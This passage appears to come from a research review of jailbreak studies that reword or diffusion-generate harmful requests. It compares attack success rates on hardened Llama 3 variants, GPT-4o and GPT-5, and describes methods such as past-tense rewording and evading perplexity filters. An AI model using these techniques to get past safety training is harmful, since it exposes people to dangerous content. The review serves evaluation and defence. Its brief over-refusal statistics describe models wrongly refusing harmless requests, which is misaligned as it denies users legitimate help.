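Lüdke and colleagues used a diffusion model, LLaDA-MoE, to generate 2,000 variants for each of JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, or 200,000 in total. They sent the variants to three ordinary open models and to three versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against attacks, each using a different training method. LAT disturbs the model's internal activations during training. Circuit Breakers trains the model to disrupt its own activations when it begins to produce harmful content, and MixAT trains it on a mixture of disturbed activations and attack prompts. The table gives worst-of-N scores.

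| Target | Diffusion variants | Random character changes | Best of four methods adapted to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 98% | 6% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 100% | 77% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B with MixAT | 88% | 2% | 1% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed quote figures of 91% for LAT and 93% for Circuit Breakers, which come from an earlier version of the paper.

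The top three rows don't show any advantage for diffusion, because randomly scrambling and altering characters worked just as well with the same number of attempts. The results on the hardened models are much more informative. The diffusion variants did far better there than random changes, and also better than an equal number of ordinary autoregressive paraphrases, although a different judge gave lower scores on all three models. The four adapted methods had different numbers of attempts, so the last column is a less direct comparison.

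Lüdke and colleagues also tested GPT-5, with only 100 variants per behaviour and the model's thinking set to the minimum. For 53% of the behaviours, at least one variant got a harmful reply. Random character changes succeeded for 13%, and prompts developed on Llama 3 with two other methods succeeded for 4% and 1%. Since one harmful reply in 100 was enough, the share of individual variants that succeeded could in principle be as low as 0.53%.

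Lüdke and colleagues estimate that the method also used much less compute than the adapted ones. But their estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the target, which matters in a test that needs 2,000 replies per seed. They also tried steering the generator with the target's probabilities. For the same amount of compute, this was no better than generating more variants without steering.

Lüdke and colleagues also report that prompts become steadily more harmful as the generator fills them in, and take this as evidence that the diffusion process itself optimizes for harmful replies. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because their graph covers only attacks that eventually succeeded, and half-finished versions of those prompts would tend to score lower anyway.

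### What makes a good generator

The choice of diffusion model made a large difference on the hardened targets.

| Generator | Training tokens | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.58 trillion | 3% | 39% | 5% |
| LLaDA | 2.3 trillion | 96% | 98% | 80% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 20 trillion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Lüdke and colleagues take this as confirmation that more training data makes a better generator. The trend is consistent with that claim, but three models can't establish it, because they also differ in other ways. Dream began as the autoregressive model Qwen2.5, which Lüdke and colleagues give as a second reason for its poor results. Its token count also leaves out the text Qwen2.5 had already been trained on. Of the two models that were diffusion models from the start, the one with nearly nine times as much training data did only 2 to 8 percentage points better,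 though two of the targets left little room for improvement.

Dream beat LLaDA on most standard benchmarks in its developers' tests but was far worse at this task, so general ability is evidently not the deciding factor.

Dream's results on the ordinary models are weak evidence that shared training matters. Its prompts succeeded on 100% of the behaviours against Qwen 2.5, which it was derived from, compared with 76% against Phi 4 Mini and 70% against Llama 3. Related models may have similar weaknesses, which would explain the difference. But Qwen 2.5 may also be easier to attack, since prompts that another method developed on Llama 3 also worked much better on Qwen 2.5 than on Phi 4 Mini.

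Diffusion models with instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, performed poorly as generators. This is unsurprising, since LLaDA's fine-tuning trained it to predict only the replies, not the prompts. Lüdke and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce misuse by releasing only the instruction-tuned versions, but the base versions of the three models in the table are already public.

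### Fluency and variety of the pools

The reply-conditioned variants had about the same perplexity as harmless prompts from two public datasets and as JailbreakBench's original requests. This matters for filters that block prompts with unusually high perplexity. Such filters would catch many prompts from GCG, an older method that adds strings of odd tokens to a request. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, GCG prompts averaged a perplexity of about 1,720.

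Lüdke and colleagues also take low perplexity as a sign that the variants remain meaningful. They may well be meaningful, but a fluent variant can still be a different request from the original. In the book-club example, "Who is the murder victim in the novel?" should also have low perplexity.

Lüdke and colleagues measured variety by comparing the prompts' embeddings in pairs, and found that the diffusion variants were the least similar and so the most diverse. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* also reports more diverse samples from diffusion. However, the baselines were not very strong. Random character changes leave the seed's words largely recognizable, and GCG keeps the seed and adds to it, so both produce similar prompts. Embeddings also become less similar when the request itself changes from one variant to another, so some of the measured diversity may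 be a loss of intent.

DiffusionAttacker's advantage in variety was smaller. On Llama 3, its self-BLEU was 0.442, compared with 0.459 for the next most varied method. Alotaibi and Ahmed suspect that part of its lead over one autoregressive method comes from random sampling, because that method always chose the most probable token. Autoregressive models can also sample at random.

### Gaps in the evidence

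Few papers use diffusion to attack text models. Alotaibi and Ahmed screened 154 papers for their survey and found four, compared with eighteen that attack image classifiers. Three of the four are described above, and the fourth attacks programs that sort text by sentiment or topic.

They also criticize these papers for relying on access to the target's internals, and write that three of the four train with the target's gradients, but their own table lists only DiffusionAttacker as doing so. DART learns from the target's replies, and the paper on text classifiers uses a substitute for the target. The criticism is fair for DiffusionAttacker, whose high scores come partly from that access.

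More seriously, none of the four papers tested its prompts against modern input filters such as Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. Low perplexity helps a prompt past a perplexity filter, but a filter that recognizes harmful requests might still stop it. Newer work has started to test this. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, 2026) reports lower detection rates than other methods against both kinds of filter, and Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report improved success against a hardened model with an additional detector.

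All four papers also use single prompts. Nöther and colleagues, for instance, kept only the first message of each conversation in their data. The results therefore don't cover users who reword a request after a refusal or lead up to it over several messages.

The models targeted in these studies are now old. DART's targets date from 2023 or earlier, and DiffusionAttacker's main open targets are from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5 is the newest target in the three chatbot studies, but Lüdke and colleagues used the August 2025 version, which is more than a year old.

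## Whether the variants still make the same request

A variant generated by a diffusion model may not keep its seed's meaning, so a tester has to check that the variants still make the same request before calling them paraphrases. Nobody can read all 200,000 variants, so most of the checking has to be automatic.

### Ways to check a variant

The check that takes the least work is to compare the embeddings of the seed and the variant, and accept the variant if their cosine similarity is above some threshold. Cosine similarity tends to be high for texts that share a topic and most of their words. In the book-club example, "Who is the murder victim in the novel?" would probably pass, and "So, whodunnit?" might not.

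An attack's measured success can depend on the threshold for how similar its variants must be to the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two attacks on programs that classify reviews as positive or negative. Both attacks used embeddings to help choose supposed synonyms, then swapped them in until the program changed its answer. One swap turned "riveting" into "baffling". People rated how well the changes preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant they agreed that the meaning was preserved. The two attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues then raised one attack's similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, and its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

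A pool's average similarity is also a poor guide to the variants that succeed. In one comparison that Nöther and colleagues ran for DART, an uncensored Llama 2 rewrote the reference prompts without any feedback from the target models. The average similarity was 0.69 for every target. But among the targets' toxic replies, annotators found that 69% of Vicuna's and 97% of Llama 2's still related to the reference prompt. These percentages are rough because fewer than 2% of the prompts drew toxic replies. Successful variants are not a random sample of the pool, and they may have drifted more than the rest.

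Zhou and colleagues used a different automatic check for their paraphrases, which they made by translating each seed into a distant language and back. They compared the characters of the two texts with the ratio

$$r=\frac{2M}{T}$$

where *M* is the number of characters in matching runs and *T* is the total number of characters in both texts. They accepted a paraphrase if *r* was between 0.30 and 0.88. A lower value might mean that the meaning had drifted, and a very high one that the wording had hardly changed. Applied to the book-club seed, "Who is the murderer in the novel?", the rule gives these results:

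| Variant | *r* | Result | Same request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which character committed the murder? | 0.46 | Accepted | Yes |
| Who is the murder victim in the novel? | 0.87 | Accepted | No |
| So, whodunnit? | 0.26 | Flagged | Yes |

After this first filter, Zhou and colleagues gave each variant and its seed to a judge model, which rated 82% to 94% of the variants as preserving the intent, depending on the type of rewording. A good judge model should easily distinguish a question about the victim from one about the murderer. "How does the novel end?" is harder to judge, because an honest answer would normally reveal the murderer, and a lenient judge might pass it as the same request. A strict judge might reject "If I had finished the book, whose name would I know as the killer's?" as merely hypothetical, although it asks for the same name. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that no standard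 benchmark exists for this task. They also used the same model to label the replies, so a systematic error in that model could affect both measurements.

Human raters make mistakes too, partly because of how testers phrase the rating question. Morris and colleagues point out that many studies asked raters how "similar" two texts were, and people may call texts similar when they differ by only a few words. The victim question would score well on that measure. Asking whether the meaning is the same should work better, though a rater who doesn't know the word "whodunnit" could still reject a good paraphrase. Nöther and colleagues' annotators could also accept the victim question, because a reply that names the victim is clearly related to a question about the murderer.

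Reading every variant is slow, but testers can read only the successful ones. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimates a "real" attack success rate, which counts a success only if human annotators agree that the text kept its meaning. A worst-of-N score requires even less reading, because testers can stop once they find one successful variant of a seed prompt that still makes the same request.

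### The ordinary-paraphrase control

In a control experiment, Lüdke and colleagues had two autoregressive models, the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and an uncensored version of it, write 2,000 paraphrases of each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. They told the models not to alter the underlying request, then sent the paraphrases to the three hardened versions of Llama 3.

The table gives worst-of-N scores. Its top row comes from *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, which tested the same three models on JailbreakBench by sending each request 1,000 times in its original wording.

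| Prompts for each behaviour | LAT | Circuit Breakers | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 1,000 times | 1% | 13% | 1% |
| 2,000 paraphrases, instruction-tuned Llama 3 | 34% | 28% | 12% |
| 2,000 paraphrases, uncensored Llama 3 | 59% | 41% | 20% |
| 2,000 reply-conditioned variants | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Ordinary paraphrases succeeded much more often than repetition of the seed. The two papers used different numbers of attempts, but doubling the attempts is unlikely to raise the success rate against LAT from 1% to 59%. Unless the uncensored model often changed the request despite its instructions, the hardened models' refusals depend on wording.

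*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) provides some independent support. It tests a defence meant to disrupt attacks by rewriting each incoming prompt while preserving its meaning. Against attacks that relied on meaning rather than odd strings of characters, the rewriting raised the average success rate by 2.67 percentage points, to 16%. Success rose from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite, but stayed at or near zero on the more resistant models. One explanation in the paper is that some rewrites happened to put the request in a form the model had not learned to refuse. The increase is small, but the rewriter was not designed to find such forms.

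### Paraphrasers that refuse

The instruction-tuned paraphraser did worse than the uncensored one partly because it refused to rewrite what Lüdke and colleagues call "a significant fraction" of the harmful prompts. This makes the second row of the table a poor estimate of what paraphrasing can do. The paraphraser and the targets are all versions of Llama 3, so the paraphraser probably refused most often on the seeds that the targets refuse most firmly.

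There is no obvious way to score the missing seeds. Suppose a tester has ten seeds, each asking for a different secret of the novel, and the paraphraser refuses to reword four of them. The assistant gives away three of the other six secrets. Dropping the four missing seeds gives a rate of 50%, and counting them as safe gives 30%. If the assistant would have given away one of those four secrets, the rate for all ten would have been 40%, so dropping the missing seeds would overstate the rate and counting them as safe would understate it.

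A paraphraser can also soften a request instead of refusing it. It might turn "Who is the murderer?" into "What makes a fictional murderer memorable?", and the assistant would then get credit for a harmless answer. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by producing three of their four types of rewording with machine translation and a rule-based program, which never refuse. They produced the fourth with a language model, using instructions that suppress refusal, and this type preserved the original intent least often.

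Uncensored models are another way around refusals. Nöther and colleagues used one because the regular Llama 2 refused to rewrite harmful instructions at all. But removing a model's refusals may also change how it paraphrases, so the 25-point difference between the two paraphrasers on LAT may not be due to refusal bias alone. A base diffusion model has had no refusal training, which is an advantage for building paraphrase pools.

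### Two readings of the remaining gap

Even the uncensored paraphraser was 39 to 68 percentage points behind the reply-conditioned variants. Lüdke and colleagues wanted to know whether their method worked only because it produced many natural rewrites, and the gap suggests that this was not the only reason. They attribute the gap to generating requests backwards from a reply, which would let the diffusion model cover more of the wordings that the targets fail to refuse. That is plausible, because a paraphraser that starts from the seed will tend to keep its structure, and 2,000 of its outputs may include many near-duplicates.

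The gap could also arise because the reply-conditioned variants are often different requests, which the targets are more likely to fulfill. The control can't rule this out. It also changed several things at once. The diffusion model had a target reply and could add background text, while the paraphrasers had only the seed and were told to output only the reworded request.

An intent check would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Lüdke and colleagues don't report one. They do print three successful variants next to their seeds:

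- One repeats the seed's question almost word for word after some background text.
- In another, the seed asks for a certain kind of message, and the variant asks for a notice about receiving such a message.
- In the remaining case, the seed asks for a speech with a specific aim, and the variant asks for an example of the broad category to which such a speech would belong.

The last two variants are like asking for a spoiler warning, or for an example of a spoiler, instead of the murderer's name. Only the variant with the added background clearly makes the same request as its seed. Three hand-picked examples can't show how common drift is, but they show that it occurs among the successful variants. Drift didn't necessarily make the reply harmless, since the reply to the request for a notice included the kind of message the seed had asked for.

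Lüdke and colleagues considered fixing the opening words of each prompt, which could have guided its meaning. They decided against it after finding that it reduced the attack's success and made the prompts less varied. The fixed opening may have lowered success by excluding useful wordings, or by keeping the prompts closer to requests that the targets refuse.

The high scores could still be correct even if the variants often drifted. If only 5% of the 2,000 variants for a seed preserved its intent, the pool would still contain 100 real paraphrases, and one success among them would be enough for the seed to count as a success. Discarding the drifted variants and recounting would show whether the scores are right. Zhou and colleagues did this with much smaller pools and the result barely changed, but their variants all started from the seed. The result might well change more for reply-conditioned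 variants.

### Equal treatment or safe output

Whether drift matters at all depends on what the model is supposed to do. One principle, input invariance, requires a model *f* to treat equivalent inputs alike:

$$f(x')\approx f(x)\quad\text{whenever } x' \text{ means the same as } x$$

For a chatbot, "alike" means that it refuses both requests or answers both, not that it uses the same words. The other principle, output safety, requires

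$$h(f(x))=0\quad\text{for every prompt } x$$

where *h* is 1 if a reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. Output safety doesn't mention a seed, so there is no meaning to preserve.

Input invariance comes from work on classifiers. A classifier should still label a positive film review as positive when someone replaces a few words with synonyms, but not when the replacements turn it into a complaint. Ignoring this difference can make a classifier less accurate, as happened when Morris and colleagues used the looser synonym swaps as training examples. Swaps that met the stricter limits did not reduce accuracy.

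*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* argues that output safety is the right principle for chatbots. It treats prompts mainly as triggers for harmful replies, and it selects variants for training by how harmful the replies are, without checking what the variants mean. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes the software Lüdke and colleagues used for their comparison attacks, makes a related point. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much they may change an image, but a chatbot's user can type almost anything, so testing chatbots under a similar limit reveals little about realistic attacks. Both papers share authors with Lüdke and colleagues' study, so their agreement isn't independent. The argument is still sound. If the book-club assistant names the murderer when someone asks how the novel ends, it has revealed the secret whether or not the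 question was a paraphrase.

Output safety is the right principle when searching for prompts that elicit harmful content, but a test of consistency should use input invariance. The reply-conditioned results can therefore support the claim that, for 98% of the behaviours on LAT, some prompt elicits harmful content. They don't establish that rewording the request is enough to overcome the refusal that often.

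Another problem with the formula for output safety is that *h* depends only on the reply, but a judge often needs to know the question to tell whether an answer is harmful. For example, "The gardener" gives away the secret if the question was "Who is the murderer?" but not if it was "Who finds the body?"

### What the judge compares the reply with

In a pool of variants, each reply has two possible questions to go with it, the seed and the variant. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, define success as a judgement *J*(*q*, *y*) on a reply *y* and the benchmark's original goal *q*, which is the seed. The judge that Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* also takes the original forbidden request and the reply. Its score is

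$$\text{score}=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where *r* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and *s* and *c* rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is.

Such a judge can count an innocent answer as a success if it is given the variant instead of the seed. Suppose the variant is "Who is the murder victim in the novel?" and the assistant replies, "The victim is the colonel, whom the maid finds dead in the library." The reply is a specific and convincing answer to the variant, so it could get 5 on both ratings and a score of 1. But it is useless as an answer to the seed because it doesn't say who the murderer is.

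A judge that ignores the request can count unhelpful replies as successes. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and sent them to three models. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes, while one that followed Souly and colleagues' instructions counted 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues then read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model had treated the prompt as a translation exercise, so it neither refused nor helped.

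Showing the judge only the seed and the reply isn't always enough either. If the reply to the victim question is just "The colonel", the judge may mistake it for an attempt to name the murderer. The safest procedure is to show the judge both the variant, to make sense of the reply, and the seed, to decide what counts as a success.

Lüdke and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Souly and colleagues' judge but don't say whether they gave it the original requests or the generated variants. Their notation pairs each reply with the variant, although the judge was designed to take the original request. If they gave the judge the originals, its high scores are good evidence of unsafe output even where the variants had drifted in meaning. If they gave it the variants, some of the successes may be full answers to milder requests.

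Lüdke and colleagues also scored the replies with HarmBench's judge, which in its standard form compares a reply with the listed behaviour, not with the prompt that produced it. The scores were 82% on LAT, 91% on Circuit Breakers and 45% on MixAT. If they used that form, the targets produced the content that the seeds asked for in most cases on LAT and Circuit Breakers, but the other score for MixAT, 88%, looks much less reliable.

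## What rewording shows about how models refuse

Lüdke and colleagues didn't check the meaning of their variants, so it's hard to tell how much of their success was due to wording alone. Zhou and colleagues used far fewer variants, only five surface forms per request, but had more controls. They checked that the new forms kept the request's intent and measured how much the results varied when the wording stayed the same.

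### Five wordings of 370 requests

The 370 seed prompts cover physical harm, cyber abuse and fraud (100 each) and violent wrongdoing (70). Each has four forms besides the original English: a back-translated paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Zhou and colleagues fixed these texts in advance and sent the same ones to five models, with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to 0. The models produced 9,250 replies.

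The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer made none of the tested models. It compared each reply with the original harmful request. A human annotator also labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's labels. Zhou and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.86 for unsafe compliance overall, and still 0.81 for the mixed-language replies, where it was lowest.

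A second judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the first on 95.2% of 250 replies, but chance alone would give about 85% agreement because each judge called only about 8% of the replies unsafe. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67. The counts imply that the judges agreed on only 14 of the 26 replies that at least one called unsafe.

The table gives percentages of the 370 seeds, except in the last row, which covers 250 harmless prompts. Both Gemini models are version 2.5, and the DeepSeek model is V3.

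| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in the original wording | 7.6 | 5.4 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 18.9 |
| Back-translated paraphrase | 7.3 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| Chinese translation | 13.5 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 7.8 | 20.0 |
| Mixed English and Chinese | 7.3 | 4.3 | 15.1 | 6.5 | 19.2 |
| Indirect question | 8.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe in at least one of the five | 16.8 | 12.4 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
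| Safe in the original, unsafe in another | 9.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 13.0 | 6.2 |
| Harmless, answered in the original, refused in another | 6.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

No form had the highest unsafe rate for every model. Averaged over the five models, the back-translated paraphrases had an unsafe rate of 11.1%, slightly below the 12.4% for the original wording. Six of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the original were statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Five of these were decreases, and the only increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. Few seeds changed label in each comparison, so the tests could easily have missed smaller effects.

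Results for individual seeds changed a lot from form to form, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed most often on the original wording, at 14.9% of seeds, but 27.8% failed in at least one form because different forms caused different seeds to fail. On average, testing one form found 53% of the seeds that failed in any of the five, and testing three found 85%.

Repeated attempts usually produce more failures, even without rewording. To measure this effect, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated replies differed in wording, none of the 370 seeds went from safe to unsafe with either model. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of new failures from repetition alone is 0% to 1.0%, well below the 9.2% and 6.2% with rewording. Randomness in the models' replies therefore doesn't explain the new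 failures. Judge errors could still explain some of them, because replies to five different prompts probably vary more than five replies to the same prompt.

Loss of intent explains little of the result. The indirect questions kept the seed's intent 82.4% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for the other new forms, and this partly explains the indirect questions' low unsafe rates. But when Zhou and colleagues discarded the variants that had lost the intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's worst-of-five score fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the scores for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 did not change.

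The study has limits as evidence about paraphrasing. Only one of the four new forms is a paraphrase in the ordinary sense, and three of the four depend on the same translation software. At temperatures above 0, repeating a prompt unchanged would probably produce some failures too. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a public set for measuring over-refusal, and don't match the harmful seeds in topic. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages may be quite different for current models.

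### Many variants of one refused request

Two other projects looked more closely at individual refusals. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) wrote 25 variants of each of 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. The variants gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added limits, made the request conditional or made it more abstract. Heverin read all 3,274 replies and counted both partial and full compliance as failures.

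GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%, but GPT-4o failed to refuse at least one variant for 27.7% of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. If all variants had been equally likely to succeed, these shares would have been about 67% and 74%, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of the prompts. Heverin did not run the same wording repeatedly, so some failures may be random. Others may be answers to milder requests, since two of the five kinds of variant asked for something more general or less practical.

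In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied when models refuse harmless prompts. They wrote five paraphrases for each of 2,000 harmless seed prompts, kept those that passed automatic checks on meaning, wording and harmlessness, and sent about 10,000 prompts to nine models. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of them, but their "confusion rates" were 40.9% and 0.4%, respectively.

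To calculate the confusion rate, Anonto and colleagues compared each refused prompt with the five most similar accepted prompts, which didn't have to come from the same seed. They scored the differences in token embeddings, token probabilities and perplexity, and counted the refusals whose average score passed a threshold. They found that two models with the same refusal rate can process such pairs very differently, but the confusion rate doesn't show which model changes its decision more often when someone rewords a request.

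### Learned cues

One explanation is that models learn to refuse words and details that happened to accompany harmful requests in training. Xue, Qi and colleagues call the harmless words and details "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026). Suppose the book-club assistant learned to refuse "Can you help me settle a bet by naming the murderer?" It might also refuse "Can you help me settle a bet about the publication date?"

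To test this, researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training prompt and keep the rest. Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused only 3.6% of the resulting harmless prompts. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training data also included ordinary harmless examples, it still refused 71.4%.

They then reworded the remaining prompts in three steps, each less like the original. The refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 70.6% after the first step, 64.3% after the second and 45.4% after the third. The first step, which is the closest to true paraphrasing, made almost no difference. The later steps dropped details from the request, so the larger decreases may reflect changes in content as much as in wording. These results suggest that the triggers are closer to topics and situations than to exact phrases.

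*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports related evidence from training models on pairs of prompts that mention the same event or institution, where one prompt asks for an explanation and the other asks for advocacy. This training sharply reduced over-refusal, while refusals of the target requests stayed high. Models can evidently learn to respond to what someone asks for when the topic of the training examples doesn't predict whether to refuse.

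Xue and colleagues tested harmless prompts on older open models, so their result doesn't directly show how models treat harmful ones. If cues trigger refusals, a harmful request without those cues might get an answer, but they didn't measure this. Refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones may also have different causes. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compares 21 models and finds almost no correlation between the two (*r* = −0.03), though it does suggest that over-refusing models react to superficial signs of risk.

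### Wordings missing from the training data

Developers can't train a model on every phrasing of a harmful request, so it may have learned to refuse only requests that resemble its training examples. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, using JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o refused all of them in their original wording. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, with some randomness in the replies, it failed at least once on 3% of them. With 1,000 ordinary paraphrases of each request, it failed at least once on 67%.

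Such failures were rare among the individual paraphrases. On average, about 22 of the 1,000 succeeded against GPT-4o, compared with 264 against the older GPT-3.5, which already failed on 29% of the original seeds. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had trained on the public seeds, which would make them look safer when tested with the original wording. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Their judge also saw the paraphrase instead of the seed, which may have inflated the number of successes.

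Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) give a better-known example in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They reworded present-day requests as questions about how people had done something in the past. The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 57% with a single attempt and to 88% with 20 attempts, or 65% under a stricter judge. Questions about the future worked less well, reaching 61% after 20 attempts under the first judge.

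Their next experiment is the most direct evidence that models fail to refuse past-tense requests because their training lacked such examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on past-tense versions of half the requests, with refusals as the replies, and tested it on the other half. When these examples made up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, so the model had learned to refuse past-tense requests it hadn't seen in training. But it also refused more harmless requests, 22% instead of 3%.

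The experiment shows that more examples can close the gap, but not what caused it. Models might have seen few past-tense requests, or they might have learned that questions about history are usually innocent. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) calls the second possibility "temporal moral relativism". If that is the cause, the model is responding to the request's apparent purpose, and a historical question isn't quite the same request as the seed.

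Past-tense rewording still worked on OpenAI's first reasoning models. Its success rates were 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the answers tended to be less specific. *PAST2HARM* (2026) reports successes with an adaptive version of the attack on newer models that handle images, but also finds that the models usually refused some kinds of request in either tense.

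### Refusal as one stock output

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) instead hypothesize that models often learn refusal as one stock reply with little connection to the meaning of the request. When they sent 1,000 harmful instructions to Llama 3 8B, about half of the replies began with the same words. On ordinary instructions, the most common opening appeared in about 1% of replies.

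They then trained models to give one of three replies to harmful prompts: a fixed refusal, a fixed irrelevant sentence, or a natural response written for that prompt. The models learned the fixed refusal and the irrelevant sentence about equally fast, in roughly 100 training steps. The gradient, which determines how far training changes the weights, was also similar in size for the fixed refusal (58.6) and an arbitrary fixed string (54.4), but much smaller for natural responses (7.3).

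Further training on harmless instructions weakened refusals learned this way. The share of harmful replies from Llama 3 rose from 42% to 80% with fixed refusals, and from 35% to 61% with natural responses.

These experiments measure how well safety survives further training, not rewording. One result counts against extending the hypothesis to paraphrases, because the models also gave the fixed refusal to harmful prompts they had not seen in training, at least within the same dataset. If wording matters, the weakness would have to be in whatever triggers the refusal.

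Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, offer some support for the idea that different kinds of refusal share a common switch. They compared the internal activations behind 11 kinds of refusal, from declining harmful requests to asking for missing information. Each kind had its own direction, meaning its own pattern of change in the activations. But pushing the activations along any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal.

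The hypothesis probably applies less to models whose training replies vary. According to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), most refusals in one common safety-training dataset continue with a reason. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but trained the later GPT-5 Thinking on safe completions. A model that can give a safe partial answer doesn't rely on one stock reply to respond safely.

### General instability

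Wording can affect almost anything a language model does, so refusals may not be unusually sensitive to it. Heverin cites several studies in which formatting or punctuation changed a model's accuracy on ordinary tasks. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) finds large shifts in small open models too. A Gemma model gave one type of response 35% of the time, which rose to 96% when a conversation was framed as documentation.

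The results for harmless prompts in Zhou and colleagues' experiment fit this explanation. Between 6% and 18% of these prompts were answered in their original form but refused in some other form. That is similar to the 5% to 13% of harmful prompts whose responses went from safe to unsafe. If rewording only weakened safety, we would expect few new refusals.

XSTest's harmless prompts are deliberately similar to dangerous ones, so new refusals could come from learned cues as well as from general instability. A better control would also include harmless requests that don't look risky.

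### Requests that stay refused

In Heverin's results, the content of the request mattered more than its phrasing. Variants that asked for ransom notes succeeded 16.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 24.0% on GPT-4.1. The rates for code that records keystrokes were 6.7% and 9.3%. Requests for malware code never succeeded on either model. The kind of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect.

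*Introspective Coupling* (2026) also describes refusal as highly stable. It varies the description of the user in the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the conversation) and finds that a change from answering to refusing is extremely rare. This tests context, not paraphrases, but it is evidence against the idea that refusals are fragile in general.

A simple threshold could produce both the stable refusals and the fragile ones. Suppose a model refuses a prompt *x* when

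$$h(x)+w(x)>\theta$$

where *h* depends on what the prompt asks for, *w* on how it is phrased, and $\theta$ is the threshold. If $\theta$ is 5 and wording can add or subtract at most 1, a request with an *h* of 9 is always refused and one with an *h* of 2 never is. Only requests between 4 and 6 can go either way. This would explain why Heverin's failures clustered in a minority of prompts, but it leaves open what determines *w*, and a large pool may contain much bigger wording effects than 25 variants do.

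Results for newer models are mixed. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a single persuasive rewording, sent without feedback from the model, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) still lists "Soft Paraphrase" among the three leading kinds of single-message failure in recent frontier models.

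*DeflectBench* (2026) asked four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write misleading arguments. Framing changed refusal rates sharply, but the claim under discussion did not. Refusals collapsed when the user asked for coaching, but between 89% and 99% of the resulting answers labelled the faulty reasoning as such, so the models had arguably fulfilled a different, educational request. This may explain the apparent conflict with Heverin. The type of argument also mattered. Claude usually refused to write personal attacks but accepted requests for arguments that changed the subject.

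### Predictions for a diffusion-generated pool

The four explanations imply different results for a large pool of variants, if a tester first removes the variants that no longer have the seed prompt's intent.

| Explanation | Harmful variants that should succeed | Harmless variants from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cues | Those without details that accompanied refusals in training | Refused when they contain such details |
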